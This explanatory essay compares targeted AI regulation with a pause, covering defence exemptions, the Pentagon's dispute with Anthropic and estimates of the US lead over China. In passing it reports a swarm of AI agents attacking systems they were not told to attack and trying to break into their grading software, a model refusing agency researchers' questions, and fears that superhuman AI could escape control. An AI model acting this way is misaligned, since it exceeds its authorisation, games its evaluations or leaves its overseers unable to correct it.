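# Targeted AI regulation or a pause: what each means for defence, and how to tell them apart

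## What do people mean by "smart regulation" of AI, and by a pause?

"Smart regulation" of artificial intelligence (AI) is a slogan for rules that reduce the technology's dangers without stopping its progress. A pause is a halt to developing or releasing some class of AI systems. Since 2023, several American defence officials, legislators and technology executives have rejected a pause, mostly arguing that China would use the time to overtake the United States, and many of them have proposed lighter rules instead. Others, including the heads of two leading AI companies, now want progress to slow down without stopping. People on every side use these terms loosely.

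### The terms

The dispute is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic both build them. As new models overtake older ones, a rule for frontier models covers different systems each year unless its drafters tie it to a fixed measure.

Much of this technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military purposes. In *AI Is Already at War*, Flournoy (2023) gave examples similar to commercial uses: the American armed forces use AI to predict when ships and fighter jets will need maintenance, and intelligence analysts use it to find tanks in hours of video. Michèle Flournoy was an under secretary of defense in the Obama administration and has advised two companies whose AI the military uses. She also wrote that the Pentagon will never attract as many AI experts as private companies do, so it has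 to rely on theirs. Rules for civilian laboratories therefore also affect the armed forces, which are customers of the same industry.

Targeted regulation is the neutral term for rules that apply to named systems, risks or uses while other development continues. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, proposed such a rule at a Senate hearing in the spring of 2023, according to TechTarget's *U.S. senator says pausing AI development a risk to U.S.* Companies would have to report to the government when they built very large computing clusters or trained models above a certain size, but they could continue training after reporting.

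Under a pause, developers would have to stop the work it covers. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a current example, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would halt work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. A pause imposed by law in this way is a moratorium. It ends when some condition is met, whereas a ban has no end date. A de facto pause is a rule that nobody calls a pause but that stops the work in practice, because developers cannot meet its conditions or never receive approval.

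Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", only that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders check the result. Anthropic has since provided an example. On 30 November it postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities from data, by at least six weeks to improve safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Smaller experiments continue, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), whose headline nevertheless calls the delay a pause. The delay does pause that one training run, but the company as a whole,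 and even more so the industry, is only slowing down.

The phrase "smart regulation" predates the current debate about AI. Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky's 1998 book on environmental policy, *Smart Regulation*, argued that governments do better with a combination of tools (inspections, taxes, industry self-regulation, pressure from banks and campaign groups) than with any one of them. "Smart" referred to this mix and did not mean that the rules would be few or gentle.

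In the AI debate, "smart regulation" and similar phrases can mean almost anything short of a general halt, so people who use them may disagree about policy. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analytics and defence contractor Palantir, supports "reasonable guidelines", by which he mainly means civil and criminal liability for companies and their executives, according to Financial Express' *Palantir CEO joins Altman, Musk in demanding AI guardrails*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wants a "framework" because he thinks Congress might otherwise write something that "could kill the industry", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Amodei speaks of "well-considered regulation" and wants Congress to legislate.

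### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 essays

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many academics signed it. They wrote that powerful AI should be developed only once people were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable.

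Officials were quick to reject a pause. At the Senate hearing where Matheny spoke, Senator Mike Rounds, the senior Republican on the cybersecurity subcommittee, said that "the greater risk is taking a pause while our competitors leap ahead". In May John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, told an intelligence conference that some people had advocated "taking a knee for six months", but he ruled that out, "not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community". *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) gives his reason as fear of ceding the lead to China or Russia. Sherman added that the United States could develop AI responsibly, in keeping with its democratic values, without pausing.

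Sherman and the signatories may not have been talking about the same thing. To show what the military had at stake, Demarest cited a federal count of at least 685 AI projects under way at the Pentagon in early 2021, including navigation and targeting for a future Army vehicle. Those projects were already under way two years before the letter, so they cannot have depended on the systems whose training the signatories wanted to stop. A narrow halt to the largest training runs would not have affected most of that work. Sherman's refusal makes more sense as a worry about what the military would want to buy next.

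Matheny had a different objection, which has held up better. He told the senators it was "unclear how we would use that pause", and that a halt in development would also delay the research governments need to work out which guardrails are necessary. The alternatives he listed were export controls on advanced chips, the reporting rule, a general method for testing the security of AI systems before deployment, and contract terms requiring cloud companies and AI developers to screen their customers. Josh Lospinoso, the head of a cybersecurity company, told the same hearing that a country that stopped developing AI would also lose its influence over the norms for using it.

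Flournoy made the fullest case against a halt that autumn. She argued that stopping American AI progress was impossible, because the mathematics is widely known, the skills have spread and the commercial motive is strong. She also thought that trying would be a mistake, since China is working to surpass the United States in military AI and could end up with forces that operate faster than American forces can. These arguments are in tension. If nobody can bring about a halt, it cannot weaken the American military, so the danger she described arises only if American companies obey and Chinese ones do not. She was not against rules. She warned that AI could pick the wrong targets in war, and that an adversary could corrupt the data on which American systems rely. She asked the Pentagon to strengthen its guardrails and testing while it adopted AI faster.

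Amodei says he would have sided with the refusers in 2023. In September 2026 he wrote that the idea "made little sense back then", and he shared Matheny's objection that it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, so researchers had little to work with when studying their potential for deception or sabotage. Current models do give researchers that material. He thinks a delay of even a year or two, spent on making models reliably do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

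Two things changed Amodei's mind about the urgency. One was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems building more capable AI systems, which he thinks has sped up progress sharply since the summer of 2026. The other was a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own). The agents attacked systems they had no instructions to attack and tried to break into the software that was grading them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's worry, not a measured forecast.

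Rivals backed him within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Musk, who now runs the AI company xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the broad idea without making the same commitments, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed it but wanted the evaluators to include academics and other countries. The same month, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Company heads were now asking, on safety grounds, for part of what the 2023 signatories had wanted, though none asked for a general halt.

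### Who stands where in late 2026

President Donald Trump opposes any slowdown. He sees AI leadership as a contest with China, and within two days of Amodei's essay he told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins at AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He later called the push for a slowdown "a hoax". His allies think the warnings are overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

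His administration's AI policy relies on promises. In late September six companies signed a White House accord to monitor their own models and hire outside auditors, and Trump called it morally binding. In October he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" (he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence") to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days and to prevent "overregulation", according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Its members may struggle to agree on that, since *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described the Cabinet as fiercely divided. Michael, the task force's vice chair, is the closest the current debate has to a Pentagon voice. He wants the public to trust the companies so that Congress does not pass a harsher law.

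Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers train on, wants the country to keep moving fast while managing the risks, because of the competition with China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said government need not intervene because the market will punish laboratories that neglect alignment (making models behave as people intend). Such a laboratory, he said, "will fall behind". Both men have money at stake, as does Amodei, whose company went public in November.

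Karp does not ask for a slowdown either, but he trusts the companies less than Zuckerberg does. He wants enforcement through the courts, because he thinks people will take care to avoid damage if they must pay for it or go to prison. He sees a new regulatory agency as a poor substitute. He also thinks some AI companies have exposed themselves to so many lawsuits by training on their clients' confidential data that they may ask the government to nationalise them for protection.

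Amodei and Altman favour pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful builders can make it safe. He still wants the industry to slow down during what he considers the most dangerous period. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that a system far beyond human understanding might escape human control even if its makers had aligned it perfectly. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, and proof that safeguards are sufficient before developers pass each new level of capability.

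Sanders and Casar want the halt that everyone above rejects. They also want a permanent ban on superintelligence, which their bill defines as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Sanders thinks no one should build such a system because it could act independently of human control. A researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself, endorsed the bill.

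### After the midterms

Since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, the advocates of pacing have changed their position the most. In September, Amodei put most of his hope in evaluators inside the companies and coordination between companies. On 30 November he asked for a federal law that would include power for the government to halt a dangerous model. Altman and Brockman published their essay a few hours later. In a post printed in full in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position" for him. Anthropic and OpenAI still differ over who should decide. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* pointed out that Anthropic wants a statute, whereas OpenAI would leave the limits to an agreement among laboratories and has not named anyone to verify it.

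Sanders has repeated his call for a pause and a ban in stronger terms. He told the Senate on 2 December that AI was a "national emergency", according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He will have a few more allies, including Abdul El-Sayed, senator-elect for Michigan, who favours a pause, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who has called for a pause, a federal regulator and a ban on superintelligence. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, rightly treated Ansari's three requests as separate, since Congress could grant any one of them without the others.

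Trump has not changed his position. On 3 December his officials met the accord's signatories and agreed dates with them, including the end of the year for hiring auditors and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The commitments remain voluntary, and a day later iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) still described him as insisting that nobody can put the brakes on AI. Karp, Huang and Zuckerberg set out the views above in September, before the vote.

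The election gives weaker support for a pause than Sanders suggests. He pointed to local ballots on data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, where voters chose restrictions almost every time. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* reported that restrictions won in 44 of 45 completed counts, while Landes cited about 33 restrictive measures out of roughly 45. Campaigners had talked mostly about electricity bills, noise and the local environment, so a vote to restrict data centres doesn't necessarily reflect a view on whether OpenAI should train its next model. In one poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more of them named corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war or immigration enforcement.

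Congress's decisions in 2027 will depend partly on what its members believe about defence, because opponents of a pause cite the contest with China more often than any other reason. These opponents say that a pause would harm the country's defence, and they say or imply that the alternatives would not. Either claim could be wrong even if the other is right, so each needs to be assessed separately. A pause might do the military little harm if it covered only a few very large training runs, and a targeted rule might do it a good deal of harm if testing and approvals were slow.

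## Does exempting the military from AI rules protect it?

A defence exemption is a clause that takes military or national-security AI out of a law's scope. If armies built their own AI, an exemption would let them carry on regardless of what legislators demanded of OpenAI or Google, but the Pentagon, as Flournoy pointed out, has to rely on private companies.

### How far the military relies on commercial models

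In a January 2026 memorandum, defence secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to become "AI-first". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department runs commercial frontier models both on classified networks and on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined GenAI.mil around the end of August.

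The dependence was greatest in the Maven Smart System, which Palantir operates and the Pentagon uses as its main platform for organising intelligence. The system ran Anthropic's model, Claude. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reposted by MyJoyOnline, cites former officials and contractors who said staff saw Claude as a critical tool for sorting through vast amounts of information. Staff used it for research and intelligence analysis, and in operations against Iran. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that it was a mistake for the department to have been "solely reliant on one model". If that model had fallen behind its rivals, troops would have been stuck with it.

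Everyday office use is much shallower. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring a product to the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another pays for Claude at home and finishes in 20 minutes work that takes four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil doesn't let that official build agents or connect a model to an inbox. The Pentagon's own network causes that gap, not any AI law. An official in that position would probably gain more from better software around the current model than from getting the next model a few weeks sooner.

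So a civil rule that slowed the release of new models would most affect the intelligence analysts who use them on classified networks, the people a defence exemption is supposed to protect.

### What the European exemption covers

The European Union has the best-known exemption. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI according to the harm a given use could do. Article 2(3) exempts any system sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved, so the exemption covers private contractors as well as armies.

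The preamble to the EU AI Act gives two reasons for exempting the military (*Recital 24*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the drafters thought international law was the better place for rules on military AI because it already governs military action.

The word "exclusively" causes the difficulty, because a general-purpose model almost never has only military customers. The end of the same paragraph, which DATUREX's *Recital 24* also reprints, deals with mixed cases:

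- If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act applies to the system and the company must comply. The army may still use it for military work without the Act governing that use.
- If an army adopts a system that a company sold for civilian purposes, the military use is outside the Act, whether or not the army modifies the system.
- If someone takes a military system and uses it for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies, and whoever uses it that way must make sure it complies.

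Suppose a company sells one model to hospitals and to a defence ministry. The ministry is exempt from the Act when it plans a mission with the model, but the company still has to comply for its hospital customers, and both customers get a product designed with the Act in mind. If the company decides that compliance costs too much and delays or cancels its European launch, the ministry may get the model late or not at all.

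The ministry could order a separate version with no civilian buyers, which would be fully exempt, but it would have to pay the whole cost itself. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few ministries would try. Most European ministries also have the shortage of AI experts that Flournoy describes at the Pentagon.

### How civil rules reach exempt users

Deborah Cheverton's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025), written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, makes the most detailed case that exemptions don't fully shield armed forces from civil AI rules. She compared AI rules in the United States, China, the EU, Britain and Singapore with the work of bodies such as the G7 and NATO, and found little that applied directly to armed forces. She then examined how the civil rules might affect them indirectly. Defence officials had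 stayed out of the civil debate because they assumed that exemptions would insulate them. Cheverton thought they were wrong, because the boundaries of an exemption are "at best, porous" when the same technology has both civil and military uses. She identified three ways civil rules could affect the military despite an exemption.

First, civil law can reshape the market by changing which companies sell AI and what they sell. Cheverton's example is antitrust. A few large companies dominate the most capable models, and if a government forced one to break up, the military would have to work with whatever remained, even though nobody had regulated its use of AI. Civil rules could also influence which skills AI workers have and which problems they want to work on. A reshaped market isn't necessarily worse for defence, though. A break-up might leave more suppliers, which Michael says he wants.

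Courts can also weaken the protection an exemption gives. Judges decide how far the exemption goes, and they rule on the other laws that AI suppliers have to obey. Cheverton saw a large risk that the EU's Court of Justice would strike down the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies send personal data across the Atlantic. Allies who develop systems together rely on companies that move data between countries, so such a ruling could slow them or add to their costs. This has not happened so far. The EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, three months after her paper came out.

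The AI Act's exemption is open to a similar challenge. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, argued that the exemption contradicts earlier EU case law and that a future ruling could narrow it. In 2020, for example, the Court of Justice held that EU law applied when Britain required phone companies to pass data to its intelligence agencies, even though the purpose was national security. If the court reasoned the same way about AI, a private contractor working for an intelligence agency might fall under the Act. The analysis also stressed that national security, which is exempt, is hard to separate from public security, which isn't. For example, a counterterrorism tool that both spies and police use belongs to both categories.

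The third route is added cost or risk. If civil and military standards differ, someone in the supply chain has to pay to meet both, and a supplier may well pass that cost on to the defence ministry. Cheverton's more unusual example is a security risk. Suppose a law requires developers to register their models with a government. The registry could leave out algorithms made specially for the military but would still list the commercial models they run on. A hostile intelligence service that got into the registry could use it against the military.

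In the Atlantic Council paper, Cheverton then sorted civil measures by how much attention defence officials should give them, labelling the groups "be supportive", "be proactive" and "be watchful".

| Advice to defence officials | Civil measures | Her reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Support now | Technical standards; tools for assessing risk; tools for testing safety | Sharing civil tools saves money and helps military and civil systems work together |
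| Engage while the rules take shape | Rules on AI in policing and domestic security; rules on moving data between allies; special rules for generative AI | These could limit what the military can buy, or raise its price, within a few years |
| Watch | Licensing and registration databases; data protection, privacy and copyright; antitrust; legal liability | The effects are uncertain and may never need a response |

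She wrote that relying on exemptions is likely to be "ineffective at best", yet she puts both the antitrust and registry examples in the group that officials need only watch. Her tables describe what could happen, without estimating how likely or how costly it would be. The paper supports the claim that defence officials should comment on civil rules before they are final. It does not support the broader view that civil regulation is bad for defence on the whole, since she also wants defence officials to back civil standards and safety tools.

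The item on generative AI matters most for the argument about a pause. After ChatGPT appeared, EU legislators extended the AI Act to general-purpose models, whoever uses them. Cheverton warned that such rules could change what defence users can get, even where the law exempts them. A pause on frontier training would affect defence users more, since an exemption for military use would help little if nobody may build the next model.

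PrimerAI, which sells AI software to defence and intelligence customers, sponsored the paper. The council says that its authors alone are responsible for their conclusions and that donors do not determine them. PrimerAI would gain if defence officials pressed for cheaper compliance, so her call to engage deserves some caution. The sponsorship is less of a reason to doubt the three routes, which readers can check against the text of the laws. The later Anthropic dispute also supports her broader point that the military cannot insulate itself from what happens to its suppliers.

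### Losing a supplier without any regulation

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). They later disagreed over how the military could use Claude, and neither side gave way. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States.

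On 27 February 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with links to foreign adversaries. He gave the department six months to stop using the company's products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

Hegseth acted on 3 March under two procurement laws, and the difference between them decided the court cases. The first covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national-security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate what the government buys (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco threw out the designation under the first law. She also found that the government had breached the First Amendment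 by retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The Pentagon's argument was about reliability, as it feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and found that it was. It did not think the law required hostile intent by the supplier, though the dissenting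 judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did.

The government's case was weaker in parts than the result suggests. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, and Anthropic had already resolved the refusals. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. That reasoning would apply to almost any company that sells AI to the military.

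Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

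The Pentagon took longer to replace Claude than Hegseth had ordered. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago", but the BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude in the last days of September, including against Iran. The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Claude, a little over seven months after Hegseth's order. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed these systems are "not just plug and play".

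The harm from the switch is harder to judge. Michael called it "great" and said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster. But he was responsible for the switch, so his word alone doesn't settle the matter. A former senior official told the BBC that people in the department had worried about moving to OpenAI's tools. Still, in the middle of a war, the military found frontier replacements from companies willing to accept its terms.

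The Pentagon lost this supplier because the company would not accept a contract term and the Pentagon then chose to exclude it. No regulator was involved, and a defence exemption would have changed nothing because there was no AI law for the military to be exempt from. The export order of June 2026, which led to the shutdown of two Anthropic models, was a separate government action. The two sides also disagree about what the contract forbade. Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* described objections to only two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The terms Michael described would have excluded much of what the military does, while the two objections MeriTalk described would have left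 most of its work unaffected.

The ruling may also affect other suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) noted that it could turn a law about hostile or compromised suppliers into one the government can use against American companies whose restrictions conflict with military needs. Some companies will accept the Pentagon's terms. Others may decide that defence work isn't worth the risk. The Pentagon itself would then have caused Cheverton's market effect, leaving the military with fewer suppliers to choose from.

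### Alternatives to a blanket exemption

Legislators who want civil rules and a well-supplied military have at least three other designs. They differ in who decides, how quickly, and how officials or companies could abuse them.

Under a waiver, the rule applies to everyone, but an official can suspend it for a particular system. Article 46 of the AI Act lets a national regulator allow a high-risk system onto the market for a limited time while its checks are still under way, for exceptional reasons such as public security. In urgent cases the police may start using the system first and ask for permission afterwards. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and throw away the results. A defence waiver could work the same way, with a civil regulator or a defence minister deciding. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also provided for a waiver for urgent military need.

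Officials can grant a waiver almost immediately, and it leaves a record of who asked for what. It can also cover the maker, letting a company deliver one named model to the military while the civil checks continue, which a European-style exemption for military use doesn't do. But officials could treat the emergency as permanent and renew the waiver every few months until the rule is largely forgotten. A government could also trade waivers for favours, for instance by granting them faster to companies that accept its contract terms.

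A parallel classified review replaces the civil rule with a secret one. The Biden administration's national-security framework of October 2024 came close to this. It banned a short list of uses, including some in the decision process for firing nuclear weapons, and allowed a longer list of "high-impact" uses with extra oversight. Agencies had to assess the risks before deploying a system, but they made the decisions themselves. Such a review can include tests on real missions, which civil testers cannot run, and can happen at the same time as the civil tests. Its speed depends mostly on how many qualified testers have security clearance.

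Secrecy makes this the easiest design to abuse. An agency that reviews its own systems has an incentive to pass them, and outsiders cannot tell whether it carried out the review. The Anthropic case suggests that courts would offer only a limited check. The Pentagon had skipped steps that the 2018 law requires before it excludes a supplier, and the majority in Washington treated the omission as harmless. The majority also read unclear parts of the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. A secret review would need some other check, such as regular reports to the armed services committees in Congress. It would also need a statute, because a new president can revoke the last one's policy, as Trump quickly did with Biden's main executive order on AI.

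Shared standards avoid the need for a special decision, because civil and military bodies agree on common tests and a model that passes them once is acceptable to both. Cheverton favours this approach because it reduces compliance costs and, in aviation, because military and civil systems that use AI might have to share the same airspace. Standards bodies make the decisions. NATO has one of the largest, and it began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in 2023.

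NATO's 32 members take a long time to agree. Michael says that the leading AI company changes every month, perhaps every week, so a detailed standard could be out of date before anyone had signed it. Once a standard exists, though, it adds little delay to any single purchase. Any abuse would probably come from the largest suppliers, which can afford to send experts to every meeting and might steer the standard towards what their own products already do. Governments could also falsely claim to follow the standard, because NATO cannot enforce it.

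If a rule requires testing before release, shared tests with a narrow waiver would probably protect the military better than a blanket exemption. The military would get tested models, and in an emergency it could get one early. A classified review would help only with uses that civil testers can't see, such as targeting. None of these three options would have kept Claude in Maven, because the restriction there was a contract term, and only Anthropic or the Pentagon could have given way on it.

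## Would a pause weaken a country's defence?

Since a defence exemption can't supply a model that nobody may build, whether a pause would weaken the country depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. Opponents of a pause usually reason about that in four steps:

1. Ability in AI becomes military power, so the country with the best models will have an advantage in war.
2. Rivals, above all China, would not stop just because the United States had.
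3. Even if China promised to stop, nobody could verify it.
4. A pause would therefore be one-sided, and the country that paused would give away its lead.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, said on 23 September 2026 that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", MeriTalk reported. China's leader, Xi Jinping, was due in the United States hours later for talks with Trump. Trump also says that China would benefit from American restrictions. Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, predicted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* that whoever has the best models and infrastructure will probably win the twenty-first century. The essay series Situational Awareness described automated factories producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

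Amodei agrees with much of this and still wants to slow down. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as writing in September that if democracies slow by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". Amodei thinks companies can use some of that lead to work on safety, while Stanley doesn't want to give up any of it. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how many months ahead the United States is and how fast a pause would use up that lead.

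If American companies stopped training new models, the Pentagon could keep using its current ones but would lose the models those companies would have built in the meantime. Calling this "disarmament" overstates the loss, because a country that disarms gives up weapons it already has.

### How far ahead the United States is

Analysts measure the American AI lead over China in months, looking either backward or forward. The backward-looking gap is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. The forward-looking gap is how long China will take to match today's best American model. The forward-looking gap matters more for a pause because it measures how long the United States could stop advancing before China caught up.

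scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated both in July for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The analyst used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. K3 was about five months behind looking backwards. Looking forward, Moonshot and another Chinese company, Z.AI, would each need almost nine months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April, and the trend for China as a whole implied 11.

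Other estimates come from Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Kyle Chan gave one in testimony to a House committee on China, and *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives another. Amodei's figure is in his November essay, which Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) paraphrased.

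| Estimate by | Date | Months China is behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data including December 2025 | 7 on average, with a range of 4 to 14 |
| Chan | April 2026 | "Several months or more" |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 looking back; about 9 to 11 looking forward |
| IFP | August 2026 | About 8 |
| Amodei, in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase | November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 |
| ChinaTalk | December 2026 | 6 to 7, plus perhaps 2 for unreleased models |

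Amodei's figure is consistent with the others if it is read as he worded it. He said the US lead rarely exceeds six to 12 months, so a 12-month lead would be unusually long. Epoch AI's data also include a four-month gap, which is below his range. A planner who assumed a 12-month lead would be optimistic, and seven or eight months is a safer guess.

The true lead may be somewhat longer than the public record suggests. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. But on an index from Artificial Analysis, which heavily weights short coding jobs and agent tasks, the analyst scaling01 estimated that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which is roughly what a defence ministry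 wants from office software.

Open-weight models are a separate worry, since any government or criminal group can run one. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that they trail the best closed models by three to six months, citing Epoch AI. IFP puts the lag for Chinese and open-weight models together at about eight months. The two categories increasingly overlap. K3, for example, is both Chinese and the largest open-weight model so far. A pause on American training would leave all these models available, and the lag is short enough that they would keep improving during a pause of any length unless their makers stopped too.

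### What a six-month pause would cost

Let L be the lead in months, d the length of the pause in months, and f the share of the rival's progress that slows when the leader slows. While the leader stands still for d months, the rival covers d(1 − f) months of ground. So:

lead left = L − d(1 − f)

If China did not slow at all (f = 0), a six-month pause would shorten the US lead by six months. If China slowed to half its usual speed (f = 0.5), the same pause would shorten it by three. With Amodei's figure of six to 12 months for L, the remaining US lead would be zero to six months in the first case and three to nine in the second.

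| Lead before the pause | Six-month pause, f = 0 | Six-month pause, f = 0.5 | One-year pause, f = 0 | One-year pause, f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −2 | 1 | −8 | −2 |
| 6 months | 0 | 3 | −6 | 0 |
| 7 months | 1 | 4 | −5 | 1 |
| 12 months | 6 | 9 | 0 | 6 |

A minus sign means that China would be ahead. With the average lead of seven months, the United States could pause for six months and still be one month ahead, even if China never slowed. That margin is not very reassuring, because the estimates of L differ by more than a month.

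The longest pause the United States could take without falling behind is L/(1 − f). For a seven-month lead, this is seven months at f = 0 and 14 months at f = 0.5. This limit is a problem for Amodei as well as for advocates of a pause. The longer of the two delays he has in mind is two years, which would put the United States behind unless f were at least 0.5 with a 12-month lead, or above 0.7 with a seven-month lead. He can't get what he wants from American restraint alone, which helps explain why his plan also includes chip controls and talks with China.

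The effect of the bill from Sanders and Casar is harder to estimate, because d would depend on how quickly the new department wrote its rules, and a slow department could delay the industry more than a strict one. But slowing the industry would delay it less than stopping it for the same length of time. Running at half speed for six months would set it back as much as stopping for three.

Limits on computing power could set a country back even less. ChinaTalk reports that American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, and that IFP estimates this alone should give them a 13-month lead. Sixteen times as much is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, each adds a little over three months. On that assumption, an American industry that gave up half its computing power would eventually lose about three months of its lead, but would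 keep making progress.

The formula is about countries, so one company's delay sets the United States back little if its American rivals carry on, as they did when Anthropic postponed its next model. The formula also assumes that the leader resumes at its old speed, which is fairly harmless over a few months, and that f is constant, which is not harmless even over that period.

### How much China would slow down

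Nobody has measured f. War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, judged that it would be complex to work out precisely how much of China's catching up comes from copying American models. In August, the newsletter mtslive asked in *America First* whether the United States could slow the whole world by slowing itself, and called its own hopeful answer speculation without much evidence.

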